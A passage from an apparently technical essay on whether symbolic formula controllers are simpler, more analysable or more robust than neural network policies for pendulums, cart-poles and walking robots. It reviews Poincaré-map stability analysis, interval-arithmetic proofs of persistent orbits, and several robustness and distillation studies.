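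So premise 4 holds for walking even when the whole loop is simple and known exactly. Here the controller is u = 0 and the machine's dynamics are two equations with a collision rule, but reading them doesn't show whether the machine walks, limps or falls.

### How engineers test a gait

What engineers do instead is follow the motion from one footfall to the next, using the Poincaré map. Tedrake illustrates this with a rimless wheel, which is a hub with stiff spokes that rolls down a slope from spoke to spoke. This system is so simple that its map has an exact formula. If w is the wheel's angular velocity just after one spoke lands, φ half the angle between two spokes, g gravity and l the length of a spoke, then just after the next spoke lands it is

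next w = cos 2φ · √(w² + 4(g/l) sin φ sin γ)

The term under the root that contains γ is the energy gravity supplies during one step, and cos 2φ is the loss in the collision.

A wheel with eight spokes one metre long (φ = π/8) on a slope of 0.08 radians has a steady speed of 1.095 radians per second, the w that the map leaves unchanged. If a push raises the speed to 1.30, it falls to 1.20, 1.15 and 1.12 over the next three landings. The excess over the steady speed goes from 0.205 to 0.107, 0.055 and 0.028, so it roughly halves at every step.

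The factor of one half is the eigenvalue of the map. The eigenvalues of a step-to-step map are multipliers per step, so the stability test differs from the one for CartPole. A gait is stable against small disturbances if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. For the rimless wheel, the single eigenvalue is cos² 2φ, which comes entirely from the collision. If the wheel lost no speed when a spoke landed, a disturbance would neither shrink nor grow. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking*, a thesis from Delft, also attributes the stability of passive walkers to the regulating effect of the impact at heel strike, and adds that it depends on the machine's parameters. The impact that keeps such a machine walking therefore does not appear in any control formula.

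Tedrake notes that for nearly every other walker, the map is difficult or impossible to write as a formula, so engineers sample it with a simulator. They first search for a state just after footfall that recurs after one simulated step. Then they change each number in that state slightly, simulate one more step, and record how much the result changes. They put these changes in a table and compute its eigenvalues. The simplest walker has four state variables, but just after a footfall two of them determine the other two, so its table is two by two. At a slope of 0.015, one of the eigenvalues reaches −1. A step that is slightly too long then leads to one that is too short by the same amount, and the walker begins to alternate between long and short steps.

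To do this, an engineer needs the equations of motion, the collision rule, a simulator that finds the exact moment of contact, and the control formula if there is one. A four-legged robot such as the Go1 has 18 position variables and as many velocities, so the table is much larger, but a computer can still handle it. The greater difficulty is that a real robot's feet don't always land in the same order. Each of the four feet may be on or off the ground, which gives 16 combinations, each with its own equations. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* attributes the slow progress of analytical methods, even on passive two-legged walkers, to this mixture of smooth motion and sudden jumps.

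You also can't tell from the eigenvalues how the robot will respond to large disturbances. That depends on the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which it keeps walking. Obayashi and colleagues mapped the simplest walker's basin by starting it from many states and checking whether it was still walking after 50 and after 200 steps. The basin is a thin V-shaped strip, cut by narrow slits that look similar at different scales, so a slight change in the starting state can make the walker fall. The basin's shape hardly changes with the slope, even as the gait goes from regular to chaotic. It is thin because the standing leg topples like an inverted pendulum, and most starts send the hip either backwards or too far forwards before the other foot can land.

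Tedrake found the same with the compass gait, a closely related walker whose legs have substantial mass. Its basin is a narrow band around the steady motion, and he writes that it took some work to find any starting state from which it walks. The gait is stable by the eigenvalue test but would be a poor design for a machine that has to work outdoors.

### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon illustrates the general idea in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant climbs a dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and so traces an irregular path that would be hard to describe geometrically. Simon attributes the path's complexity to the surface of the beach, not to the ant. He adds that another small creature with the same home might take much the same path, and so might a machine with only a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles. He calls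 this a hypothesis, to be tested by checking whether simple rules do account for the behaviour.

A simple formula is no evidence of simple behaviour, and a network with thousands of constants may simply walk a robot in a straight line across a flat floor. The complexity of the motion depends on the ground as well as the policy.

The ant's path reflects the dunes and pebbles of the beach, but the passive walker moves irregularly even on a perfectly even slope. At 0.019 radians, its steps never repeat. The irregularity comes from the repeated interaction between the legs and the ground, in which each step starts from wherever the last one ended. Someone who knew both the ant and the beach in every detail might therefore still have to let the ant walk to find out where it goes.

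### When a formula does make the analysis easier

A defender of symbolic controllers can accept all this and still argue that a formula is the better starting point, because the closed loop has to be analysed anyway and should be easier to analyse when the controller fits on one line.

For CartPole this is correct. Half a page of algebra gave the eigenvalues, the final speed after any small initial disturbance, and the effect of friction, and it showed that tuning two constants cannot stop the cart. An engineer can also get eigenvalues for a network by linearising it numerically at upright, but they apply only to that network at that state. The formula's constants can stay as letters, so one calculation covers every value they might take. Numerical tests could only have suggested that no choice of those constants stops the cart. CartPole suits this analysis because its dynamics are smooth,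 known exactly, and small enough to write down.

Contact does not always rule this out. Tedrake describes a robot that bounces a ball on a paddle, where both move only up and down. The paddle follows a *mirror law*, which means that its height is a scaled mirror image of the ball's:

paddle height = −k · (ball height)

The factor k is a constant plus κ times the difference between the desired and the actual energy of the ball, per unit of mass. Since the two heights have opposite signs, the paddle and ball can only meet at height zero. Contact therefore always happens in the same place, and the step-to-step map has an exact formula. If w is the ball's speed just before a hit, W the desired speed, and e the bounciness of the ball (1 for a perfect bounce), then

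next w = w · [1 − ½(1 + e)κ(w² − W²)]

At w = W the map's eigenvalue is 1 − (1 + e)κW², so the juggling is stable while (1 + e)κW² is less than 2. With e = 0.8 and κ = 0.1, the law can hold the ball at any bounce height up to 57 centimetres. If the target is 60 centimetres, the ball alternates between bounces of about 72 and 45 centimetres. This is period doubling again, now caused by the constant in a control law. A reader who has the map can work this out by hand, but the limit depends on e, so a livelier ball would lower it.

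A formula can even work on ground that the robot has not seen, if someone derives it for that purpose. In the idealised hopper with a massless, springy leg, the only decision per hop is the leg's angle at landing, and for each desired height or speed a single angle achieves it on the next hop. Tedrake describes work by Ernst and colleagues, who saw that this angle changes smoothly with the height of the fall. The controller can therefore sweep the leg according to the time since the top of the hop, so that the leg is at the right angle whenever the foot meets the ground. The hopper then runs over uneven ground at constant speed without sensing it. The result relies on a leg with no mass and a landing with no loss of energy, which real robots only approximate.

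In both cases the analysis is easy because a person chose the formula to make it so. The mirror law puts every collision at height zero, and the leg sweep makes the moment of contact irrelevant. A search that scores formulae by their return does not favor laws with this property. The formula that deep symbolic policy found for Hopper's first joint is short, but the foot can land at any moment and in any posture, and no one can write down the robot's step-to-step map. To find out whether the gait is stable, an engineer has to sample the map numerically in a simulator, as with a network. The formula slightly reduces the computation in each simulated step, but evaluating the policy is seldom the slow part.

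A readable formula loses its remaining advantage on unknown terrain. A gait on rough ground is not a periodic orbit, because no two steps meet the same surface, so there is no single map whose eigenvalues would show whether the gait is stable. Each footfall has its own map, and nobody knows the next one in advance. The passive walker's gait changes when the slope differs by a few millimetres per metre, and a hillside varies by far more than that within a stride. Engineers usually run the robot over many randomly generated surfaces and count how often it falls. This test needs the controller's outputs but not its formula, so it takes the same effort whether the policy is one line long or has thousands of constants.

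## Do simple controllers have hidden failures?

The control law that deep symbolic policy found for CartPole earned a perfect return even though the cart drifted away along the track. Half a page of algebra was enough to find the drift, but few closed loops are small enough to analyze this way, and the average return barely changes when a controller fails from only a few starting states. Cyranka and colleagues searched for such failures in two small tasks, comparing formulae with neural networks trained for the same tasks. They concluded that the simpler controllers have more of these failures.

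### The design of the study

The team trained a deep network on each task with TD3, then fitted simpler controllers to its actions in the states it had visited. Some were formulae from an evolutionary symbolic regression program that could use only arithmetic, and one was a small network with a single hidden layer. Imitation alone failed here too, and a fitted pendulum formula averaged a return of −1,061. The team therefore tuned the constants of each copy to raise the return directly, using either gradients or CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples sets of numbers around the best ones so far.

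The first task was the pendulum, for which they also tested deep symbolic policy's published formula. The second was a cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole starts near hanging and the reward at each step is cos θ. For the second task, the deep network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and about 123,000 constants, the small network has 25 units and about 175 constants, and the longest formula has eight constants.

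A *persistent solution* is a motion that stays away from the desired state for a whole episode. To find one, the team ran CMA-ES again, this time searching for the starting state with the largest accumulated penalty. For the pendulum, the penalty is the reward with its sign reversed. For the cart-pole, they added half the square of each velocity to the penalty and let the cart run past the end of the track, so that a cart that never stops also counts as a failure. A second program then tried to prove that the candidate motions were real and not products of rounding errors.

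### One pendulum in four simulators

A simulator advances a pendulum in time steps. The training simulator uses *semi-implicit Euler*, which updates the angular velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. *Explicit Euler* uses the old velocity to update the angle instead. Cyranka and colleagues ran each controller under both schemes, with the original step of 0.05 seconds and with half that step. They call a controller robust if it keeps its average return when the scheme or the step changes.

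| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 (training) | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep symbolic policy's formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Own formula, tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Own formula, tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

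Each figure is an average over 100 episodes. Scores are comparable only within a column, because halving the step doubles the number of rewards collected during a swing-up of a given duration. The published formula scores −318 at half the step, close to both the −300 one would expect from doubling its original −150 and the deep network's −298. The paper describes the formula's performance as changing dramatically at the halved step too, but the averages show such a change only with explicit Euler, where the formula falls to −703 and the deep network improves slightly, to −138.

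A calculation that is not in the paper suggests why. When a rod hangs with the motor off and swings a little, the size of its swings stays the same under the semi-implicit scheme, but under explicit Euler with a 0.05-second step it grows by almost 2 per cent per step, or about 80 per cent per full swing. The artificial energy that explicit Euler adds helps a controller swing the rod up but makes it harder to stop the rod at the top, which fits the pattern in the table. Halving the step reduces the growth to about 35 per cent per swing. It also reduces the formula's loss per second, although that loss remains well above the network's.

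So the most quoted comparison, −703 against −138, tests how well each controller copes with a simulator that breaks a law of physics. It is still informative, since only the deep network copes. But the results at small steps matter more for a real rod, because there the two schemes agree and approach the continuous motion.

### Turns that never end, and a stall

At small time steps, the published formula has a failure that the averages don't reveal. The team proved that under the semi-implicit scheme, at steps of 0.01 seconds and below, there is a periodic orbit in which the rod keeps turning over without stopping at the top. At a step of 0.01 seconds, one turn takes 202 steps, or about two seconds. At 0.001 seconds, it takes 1.87 seconds under the semi-implicit scheme and 1.84 under the explicit one, so the continuous pendulum very probably has this orbit too.

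The paper's appendix gives one state on the first of these orbits, which shows what goes wrong. The rod is 0.206 radians past upright and still moving away from it at 1.02 radians per second. With the motor braking at its limit, the rod must have crossed the top at about 1.7 radians per second, but the motor can stop it only if it crosses at 1.56 or less. The rod therefore slows to about 0.7 radians per second at 23.6 degrees past upright, where gravity's torque begins to exceed the motor's maximum, and then falls. Below the horizontal, the formula adds energy, as it does in any swing-up, and the rod begins another turn.

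The team could not prove that such an orbit exists in the training simulator, though that does not rule one out. From the worst start they found there, the formula lost 874 points over 1,000 steps and the rod evidently settled. On the available evidence, the formula works when a computer evaluates it 20 times a second but can spin the rod forever at 100 times a second. CartPole's law, by contrast, failed at the slower rate.

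One of the team's own formulae, tuned by gradients and with an average return of −207, fails without any change of simulator. It has several proved orbits under the scheme and time step used in training. The rod makes a full turn in 35 to 38 steps and loses at least 0.18 points at each step. The average return doesn't reveal this endless rotation, although the large spread between episodes (a standard deviation of 183) might have made an engineer look closer.

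A shorter formula from the same search fails in a way that a reader can work out by hand. With its constants combined, it is

u = −2.23ω cos θ − 6.36 sin θ

Suppose the rod is at rest 23.6 degrees from hanging, where gravity balances the motor's full torque. The formula gives a torque of 2.54 newton-metres, which the motor limits to 2, so the rod stays where it is. During small swings around this point, the torque stays at its limit, so the velocity term has no effect. Cyranka and colleagues proved that, in the training simulator, a rod starting near this point at 0.2 radians per second is still away from upright after 1,000 steps (50 seconds), with a return of −7,483.

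Their other "worst" cases are less alarming than the low returns make them look. For one formula, the search reported a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is the score of a rod that hangs perfectly still (−π² per step). The formula has no constant term, so it gives no torque there, but the slightest nudge starts the swing-up. Many of the proved persistent solutions are slow starts that begin at or extremely near the same state and reach upright within about ten seconds. Counting every entry in the appendix as a trap would therefore overstate how often the formulae fail.

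The paper also warns that an adversary who knew of a bad orbit could steer a robot into it. This is plausible for the endless turn, since a shove that makes the rod cross the top a little too fast might be enough. But the study doesn't measure what share of starting states leads to each orbit, and how much an orbit matters in practice depends on that share.

### Proving that an orbit exists

A simulation in which a rod turns a thousand times is weak evidence that it will turn forever, because the computer rounds every number and the rounding errors might be keeping it turning. The team's proofs remove this doubt for the simulator's equations. They combine two ideas, which the logistic map from the previous section is simple enough to illustrate.

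With r = 3.2, the map alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. These are rounded guesses. The map takes 0.513 to 0.79946 and takes 0.799 to 0.51392, so neither guess leads exactly to the other. The proof that a true two-step orbit lies nearby goes as follows:

1. Compute the mismatches, which are 0.00046 and 0.00092.
2. Use the map's slopes at the two points to work out the correction that should cancel the mismatches. This is Newton's method, and here it moves neither number by more than 0.00046.
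3. Show that this correction rule brings any two candidate pairs closer together, as long as both lie within 0.01 of the guess. Here the distance between them shrinks to at most 0.222 of what it was.
4. Add up the corrections. The first is at most 0.00046, the second at most 0.222 times that, and so on, which makes less than 0.0006 in total.

Repeated corrections therefore converge to a pair that needs no correction, which is an exact orbit. No other exact orbit lies within 0.01 of the guess, because the rule would have to leave both pairs unchanged and also bring them closer together. Mathematicians call a rule that shrinks distances in this way a *contraction*.

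Step 3 makes a claim about infinitely many candidate pairs, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Instead, it uses *interval arithmetic*, which stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number and rounds outwards at every operation so that the true value always stays between them. If one number lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and another between 1.99 and 2.01, their product lies between 1.9701 and 2.0301. A single calculation with the interval from 0.503 to 0.523 covers every candidate inside it, as well as the rounding errors. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (2025) introduces the method with the logistic map and a predator-prey model, and proves that orbits of 2 to 80 steps exist.

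The pendulum calculation is the same but larger. Under explicit Euler with a step size of 0.05 seconds, the published formula's orbit has 28 steps, so the unknowns are 28 angles and 28 velocities. The list of mismatches compares each state with the one the simulator computes from its predecessor, and the last state must lead back to the first plus one full turn. Where the proof fails at a fixed step size, the team lets the step size vary slightly as an additional unknown, so some of their orbits are exact for a step size very close to the stated one.

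The theorem establishes that the orbit exists and that no other orbit lies very close to it, but not that nearby motions are drawn towards it. Cyranka and colleagues describe all their orbits as stable, reasoning that a simulation would not otherwise have found them. That inference is reasonable but isn't part of the proof. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) does prove that one particular starting state lies in the basin of attraction of a four-step cycle, but it maps the rest of that basin only numerically.

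### Where short formulae made the proofs easier

A persistent solution that doesn't repeat never returns to its starting state, so the team had to follow it from start to finish with intervals. Each step starts from the previous interval, and the intervals widen. If the width doubled at each step, an ordinary computer number would run out of its 53 binary digits after 53 steps. The team needed at least 163 binary digits to follow one pendulum solution for 1,000 steps.

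This worked for the formulae and the small networks, and for every such solution in the appendix they could guarantee the return to within a tiny margin. They could not rigorously compute the penalties for the deep network on the cart-pole at all, which they attribute to the network's width combined with the long episode. One problem with width is that interval arithmetic does not track how its numbers are related. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, though the answer is always zero. A layer with 400 units combines hundreds of quantities that all depend on the same few observations, so many errors that would cancel in reality add up instead.

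The short formulae produced worse motions, but they had a practical advantage because the team could be certain how bad those motions were.

Periodic orbits are easier to prove, because the proof checks each step separately from a known approximate state, so errors have less chance to build up. The team did prove orbits for the deep network on the cart-pole, and believed this was the first such proof for a deep neural controller. Size alone doesn't prevent such proofs. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses interval arithmetic to prove an eight-step orbit in a map of 896 variables built from a complete language model, and also proves that the orbit attracts the states immediately around it. That region is tiny, though, so the result shows little about what happens from an ordinary starting state.

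### Do more constants make a controller more robust?

Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness rises with the number of parameters. Their introduction calls the two "inversely proportional", but this is evidently a slip, since it contradicts their findings. The ranking on the pendulum supports their suggestion. The search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network. From its worst start under explicit Euler, the deep network lost 401 points over 1,000 steps, compared with 747 for the small network and 5,391 for the published formula.

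The cart-pole results are much less tidy. The table gives the largest penalty the search found over 2,000 steps, where higher numbers are worse. A pole balanced on a motionless cart would score −2,000.

| Simulator | Formula | Network with 25 hidden units | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 0.01 (training) | 29,878 | 521 | −227 |
| Semi-implicit, 0.01 | 41,447 | 2,684,697 | −307 |
| Explicit, 0.005 | 8,694 | 2,344 | 1,182 |
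| Semi-implicit, 0.005 | 11,204 | 798,442 | 396,075 |

The formula is the worst of the three only under explicit Euler. Under the semi-implicit scheme the small network's worst case is 65 times as bad as the formula's at the longer step, and at the shorter one even the deep network's is 35 times as bad. The penalties have lost touch with the task by then. A total of 2.7 million over 2,000 steps corresponds to a cart that travels at about 50 metres per second throughout, on a track that ends 2.4 metres from the centre. (The main text also states the formula's proved penalties as ten times larger than the appendix does. The search results agree with the appendix.)

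Averaging over random starts changes the ranking of the three again. Under the semi-implicit scheme at 0.01 seconds, the mean penalty was 3,123 for the formula, 1,413 for the small network and 336 for the deep one. But the small network's standard deviation was 9,670. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent with 99 of the 100 runs having a penalty of about 450 and one having a penalty of about 97,000. The formula seems to fail moderately from almost every start, while the small network seems to fail rarely but badly, so which is more robust depends on whether one cares about the typical run or the worst one.

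The formula's missing inputs also explain its failure more simply than its size does. All three cart-pole formulae use only sin θ and the pole's angular velocity, and omit the cart's position and speed, which the networks receive as inputs. The same omission made deep symbolic policy's CartPole law drift. In the worst case found, the pole settles at a lean of about 0.01 radians while the cart keeps accelerating. A fair test of the parameter count would compare the networks with a formula that includes the cart's position and speed. Such a formula might need only a few more constants.

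The team built the pendulum formulae at five sizes and tuned each in two ways, which allows a rough test of the effect of size with the observations held fixed. The table gives the worst proved return in the training simulator, over 1,000 steps or until the rod settled at the top. Size is complexity as measured by the symbolic regression program.

| Size | Tuned by CMA-ES | Tuned by gradients |
|---|---|---|
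| 7 | −7,484 | −7,483 |
| 9 | −1,409 | endless rotation |
| 13 | −1,216 | −525 |
| 17 | −674 | −870 |
| 19 | −598 | −2,010 |

With CMA-ES, the worst-case return improves steadily as the formula grows, as the claim would predict, but with gradients it doesn't. Several of these returns reflect slow starts from near the hanging position, and a different search might have found worse ones, so neither column is strong evidence for or against the claim.

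Deep networks also have persistent motions. The orbits that the team proved for the deep cart-pole controller meet their definition but are harmless, because the pole only rocks within about 3.5 degrees of upright every 0.7 seconds. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) found a more serious problem in a trained network that someone else had published for the spacecraft task LunarLander. They ran the policy from many starting positions and recorded where the craft was after a fixed time. The density of positions in clusters away from the landing pad added up to 3.9 times the peak density at the pad, and simulations restarted from those clusters never reached the pad. Many runs ended up looping in the air. They found no such trap in a pendulum network with the same method, which agrees with Cyranka and colleagues.

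Nasir and Zenati's evidence comes from simulation, and for LunarLander it covers only a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional state space, with every run starting motionless. For the pendulum, they also offer a guarantee that two starts differing by less than 0.00000003 stay within 0.05 of each other after 20 steps. This guarantee relies on a maximum estimated from a grid of samples, so it is less rigorous than an interval proof. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how chaotic the motion is under trained deep policies, and reports that small disturbances of the state can reduce their total reward. None of these results compare networks with formulae, but they make it hard to argue that a network is safe because it is large.

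The design also can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between controllers. Each task has one deep network and one small network. Apart from deep symbolic policy's published formula, all the simpler controllers were copies of the deep network that the team then tuned. One of the team's formulae might be fragile because it is short, or because it is an imperfect copy whose tuning favoured one simulator. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with more networks or tasks, and the team left higher-dimensional problems to future work.

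### Changes that a robot could meet

Changing the integration scheme is an easy way to find out whether a controller exploits a quirk of its simulator. It's a poor substitute for testing on a new robot, because explicit Euler adds energy with no physical source, which a heavier leg or weaker motor doesn't do. Changing the time step is more realistic, but in this study the step also sets how long the motor holds each command, so halving it both makes the physics more accurate and lets the controller update twice as often. Simulating the rod in very small steps while still updating the torque every 0.05 seconds would separate the two effects.

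In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) had coding agents built on three Claude models write controllers as readable Python files without neural networks. They compared these with trained networks on simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They tested the controllers under four changes that a robot could meet: a torso 20 per cent heavier, friction 30 per cent lower, motors 20 per cent weaker and gravity 10 per cent stronger.

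The readable controller with the highest return on the walker was a linear law, a weighted sum of observations plus a clock for the gait, with constants tuned by a search. It scored 5,265, compared with 4,701 for the network. It walked in every run on the unchanged body but failed in every run under each of the four changes. The trained networks weren't robust either. Under network control, the hopper stayed up in stronger gravity but always fell under two of the other changes, and the walker fell when its motors were weaker.

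A different readable controller survived all four changes on the walker in every run, but had a lower return (3,254). It used SIMBICON, a published design that steps through a few target poses and adjusts the swinging leg to keep the body balanced. On the humanoid, nine sessions had to meet both a return requirement and a robustness requirement, and two of them produced SIMBICON controllers that passed. A network trained on randomly varied bodies failed the same test. Under sideways pushes of 100 newtons, a network trained with pushes, noise and delays passed, while the controllers from all nine sessions failed.

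Wei and colleagues conclude that robustness appeared only when the task required it. The pendulum results fit that conclusion, since Cyranka and colleagues tuned their formulae for average return in one simulator, and nothing in that tuning favored formulae that would work in another. The comparison is limited because it includes only one example of each trained network, all the agents come from one company, and everything was done in simulation. But both the fragile and the robust controllers were readable programs, so simplicity alone can't explain the fragility.

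The agents also ran into the problem that the search for persistent solutions addresses, because they could test their controllers on only five random starts. The graders used 40 others, and of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had looked successful on the agent's own five. Even 40 runs without a failure leave room for a failure rate of up to 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by Wei and colleagues' calculation. A controller that falls from one start in a hundred, as the small cart-pole network may, would get through 40 runs without a fall about two times in three.

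## What is lost and gained when formulae control walking robots?

Most of the formulae described so far control one or two joints. A four-legged robot has twelve, and its feet strike the ground several times a second, so it is a harder test of whether a formula can replace a network. Acero and Li tested this most directly, on a simulated Unitree A1.

### Copying four gaits

They trained one network for each of four gaits (walking, trotting, pacing and bounding), with about 205 hours of simulated practice per gait. They then distilled each network into three kinds of simpler model. *Boosted trees* add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An *additive model* adds up lookup tables, each covering one observation or a pair of them. The third kind, *formulae*, came from an evolutionary symbolic regression program that could use addition,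 subtraction, multiplication, sine, tanh, squares and cubes.

The data came from 30 episodes of 20 seconds, or ten minutes per gait. In the first four episodes the network chose every action. In the next four it chose every second action and the distilled model chose the rest, and so on until the network chose only one action in eight. After each episode, Acero and Li added every state visited to the data, along with the network's choice of action there, and refitted the model. The gaits were unstable without this gradual handover.

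The table gives R² scores on held-out data. R² is the share of the variation in the network's actions that the model reproduces, so a perfect copy scores 1.

| Model | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Additive model | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Formulae | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

Without the network, the trees and the additive models kept all four gaits going for whole episodes. The trees earned over 10 per cent more reward than the network on walking, and both kinds of model earned 2 to 7 per cent more on the other gaits, usually because the robot followed its commanded velocity more closely. The comparison may slightly favour the trees and additive models, because the distillation covered only forward speeds of up to 0.75 metres per second, whereas the networks had also been trained on turning and walking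 backwards.

On their own, the formulae could not sustain any gait for more than a couple of cycles, and they did well only with the network's help. When the network chose every other action, the mixture scored 12 per cent higher than the alternatives on pacing and 10 per cent higher on bounding. The return fell quickly once the network chose fewer than one action in six for walking and trotting, or one in four for pacing and bounding. At 50 decisions a second, one in six means the network still acts about eight times a second.

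Acero and Li think that a longer search might have found better formulae, but the search was already very slow. They also did not tune the formulae's constants on the return, the step that made the fitted pendulum formulae work in Cyranka and colleagues' study. The result is therefore evidence against fitting formulae to a walking network's actions, but weaker evidence about searches that score formulae by how well the robot walks.

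### What the models reveal about a gait

Acero and Li measured how much each observation matters to the boosted trees by examining the tests inside the trees and, separately, by shuffling an observation's values and recording how much worse the predictions became. Both measures usually ranked the robot's previous action first. The gait's phase, which a small state machine tracks and passes to the policy as an observation, often came next. For pacing, however, the height of the feet sometimes ranked at the top.

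The previous action may rank high in this ranking because the targets change smoothly, not because it explains what makes the robot step. If a joint's target swings smoothly back and forth twice a second, then at 50 decisions a second each target is very close to the one before. A model that only repeated the last target would have an R² of about 0.94, yet it would freeze the robot in one posture.

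Errors can also build up through the previous action, which is one of the inputs to the next decision. An error in one target therefore affects that decision directly, as well as through the body's motion. When the network chooses every second action, it keeps replacing that input with a good one, which may be why the mixture walked and the formulae alone did not. Acero and Li don't discuss this, and nobody has tested it on their models.

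The additive models ranked the observations differently from the trees, although both walked well. The additive models are easier to inspect because one can plot each lookup table. In the trotting policy, control of the front left hip depends partly on that foot's height and partly on a second table, which combines the hind right thigh's last target and present position. The second table contributes almost nothing unless the target and position have opposite signs, which means the thigh is far from where the controller sent it. These diagonal legs move together in a trot, so the front hip may be responding to a hind leg that is lagging under load. An engineer could test this guess.

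Acero and Li gave no such account of the formulae. They write that the formulae could be studied with partial derivatives, but they left this out because the formulae performed badly and had up to 90 terms each. The models that worked are also large. Acero and Li kept the default settings of the usual software, so a boosted model probably sums 100 trees of up to eight leaves for each joint, or up to 9,600 leaves for the whole robot.

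### One leg's formulae for every leg

Deep symbolic policy replaces a trained network with formulae one motor at a time. In *Addressing Dimensional Scaling in Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Locomotion Policies*, Fransen, Bowden and Hadfield (2025) tested how this scales by building versions of the two-dimensional BipedalWalker with 2 to 128 legs and two motors per leg.

They changed the method in two ways. First, they search for the formulae for several motors at once and score them together, so the search needs no trained network. Second, because legs do much the same thing at different moments, they use one pair of formulae, for the hip and the knee, to control every leg. The inputs for each leg are its own joint readings, the body's posture, any readings of the surroundings, and a clock signal shifted by an amount particular to that leg. A walker with 128 legs then needs two formulae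 instead of 256. This sharing also works with a network, which Fransen and colleagues tried as well.

The table shows the average distance covered in 1,000 time steps, over 100 runs.

| Method | 2 legs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 21.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Deep symbolic policy | 21.3 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 9.4 | – | – | – |
| Joint search | 20.7 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
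| Network, shared legs | 20.2 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Deep symbolic policy, shared legs | 19.9 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Joint search, shared legs | 21.4 | 21.8 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.3 |

With two or four legs, the methods perform almost equally well. Under the ordinary network, the distance the robot walks drops by more than a third between 8 and 16 legs, and with 128 legs the robot barely moves. Deep symbolic policy starts from that network, so its distance drops too, and beyond 16 legs it could not finish training within 24 hours. The joint search without sharing performs worst from 8 legs upwards because it has to find 16 or more good formulae at the same time.

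Every method does much better when the legs share one controller. At 128 legs the shared formulae reach 14.3 and the shared network 13.8, against 2.0 for the ordinary network. Most of the gain therefore comes from human knowledge that legs resemble one another. The shared formulae do slightly better than the shared network at every size.

The next table gives training times, which are probably for whole runs. Fransen and colleagues label them as seconds per iteration, but each run had at least 1,000 iterations, so deep symbolic policy would have needed most of a year for 16 legs, exceeding their 24-hour limit. The times exclude training the networks from which deep symbolic policy starts.

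| Method | Training, 2 legs (s) | 16 legs (s) | 128 legs (s) | One decision, 2 legs (ns) | 16 legs (ns) | 128 legs (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 24 | 31 | 65 | 487 | 520 | 574 |
| Deep symbolic policy | 337 | 27,350 | – | 16 | 92 | – |
| Joint search | 169 | 1,409 | 7,593 | 17 | 97 | 393 |
| Network, shared legs | 26 | 46 | 89 | 781 | 856 | 921 |
| Deep symbolic policy, shared legs | 337 | 3,419 | 15,874 | 20 | 111 | 403 |
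| Joint search, shared legs | 194 | 1,679 | 8,136 | 19 | 94 | 400 |

The shared formulae are about 25 times as fast to evaluate as an ordinary network on two legs, but only 1.4 times as fast on 128, because the computer has to evaluate them once per leg. At 128 legs, they also take 91 times as long to train as the shared network. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 million nanoseconds for each one, and the network uses fewer than a thousand, so the time saved per decision is tiny.

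Fransen and colleagues present formulae as highly transparent and as a route to certified safety, but print none of the formulae they found. They also did not change the ground, the body or the simulator after training, so their study offers no evidence on robustness.

### Weighted sums of the observations

A *linear policy* sets each motor's action to a weighted sum of the observations. Researchers usually test linear policies on simulated bodies from the physics engine MuJoCo, such as Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies by trying random changes to the weights. Their policies needed about as much practice as the best neural methods of the time, and at least 15 times less computation than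 the fastest of them. The results varied a lot across the hundreds of random seeds they tested (a seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices).

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the random search did well across the MuJoCo tasks after the programmers "whitened" the observations, or rescaled them to comparable sizes. The weights apply to the rescaled numbers, so anyone reading the policy needs the scaling constants too. A linear policy can also be large. Gymnasium's humanoid has 376 observations and 17 motors, so its linear policy has 6,392 weights, not far below the 8,641 constants of Moens's pendulum network.

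Linear policies have also had trouble with bodies that are harder to control. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained them to imitate recorded behaviour and got reasonable results on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, but not on Ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time.

### Walking by the clock

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observations altogether. Their controller moves each joint's target by a formula that depends only on time:

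target = a · sin(p + φ) + b

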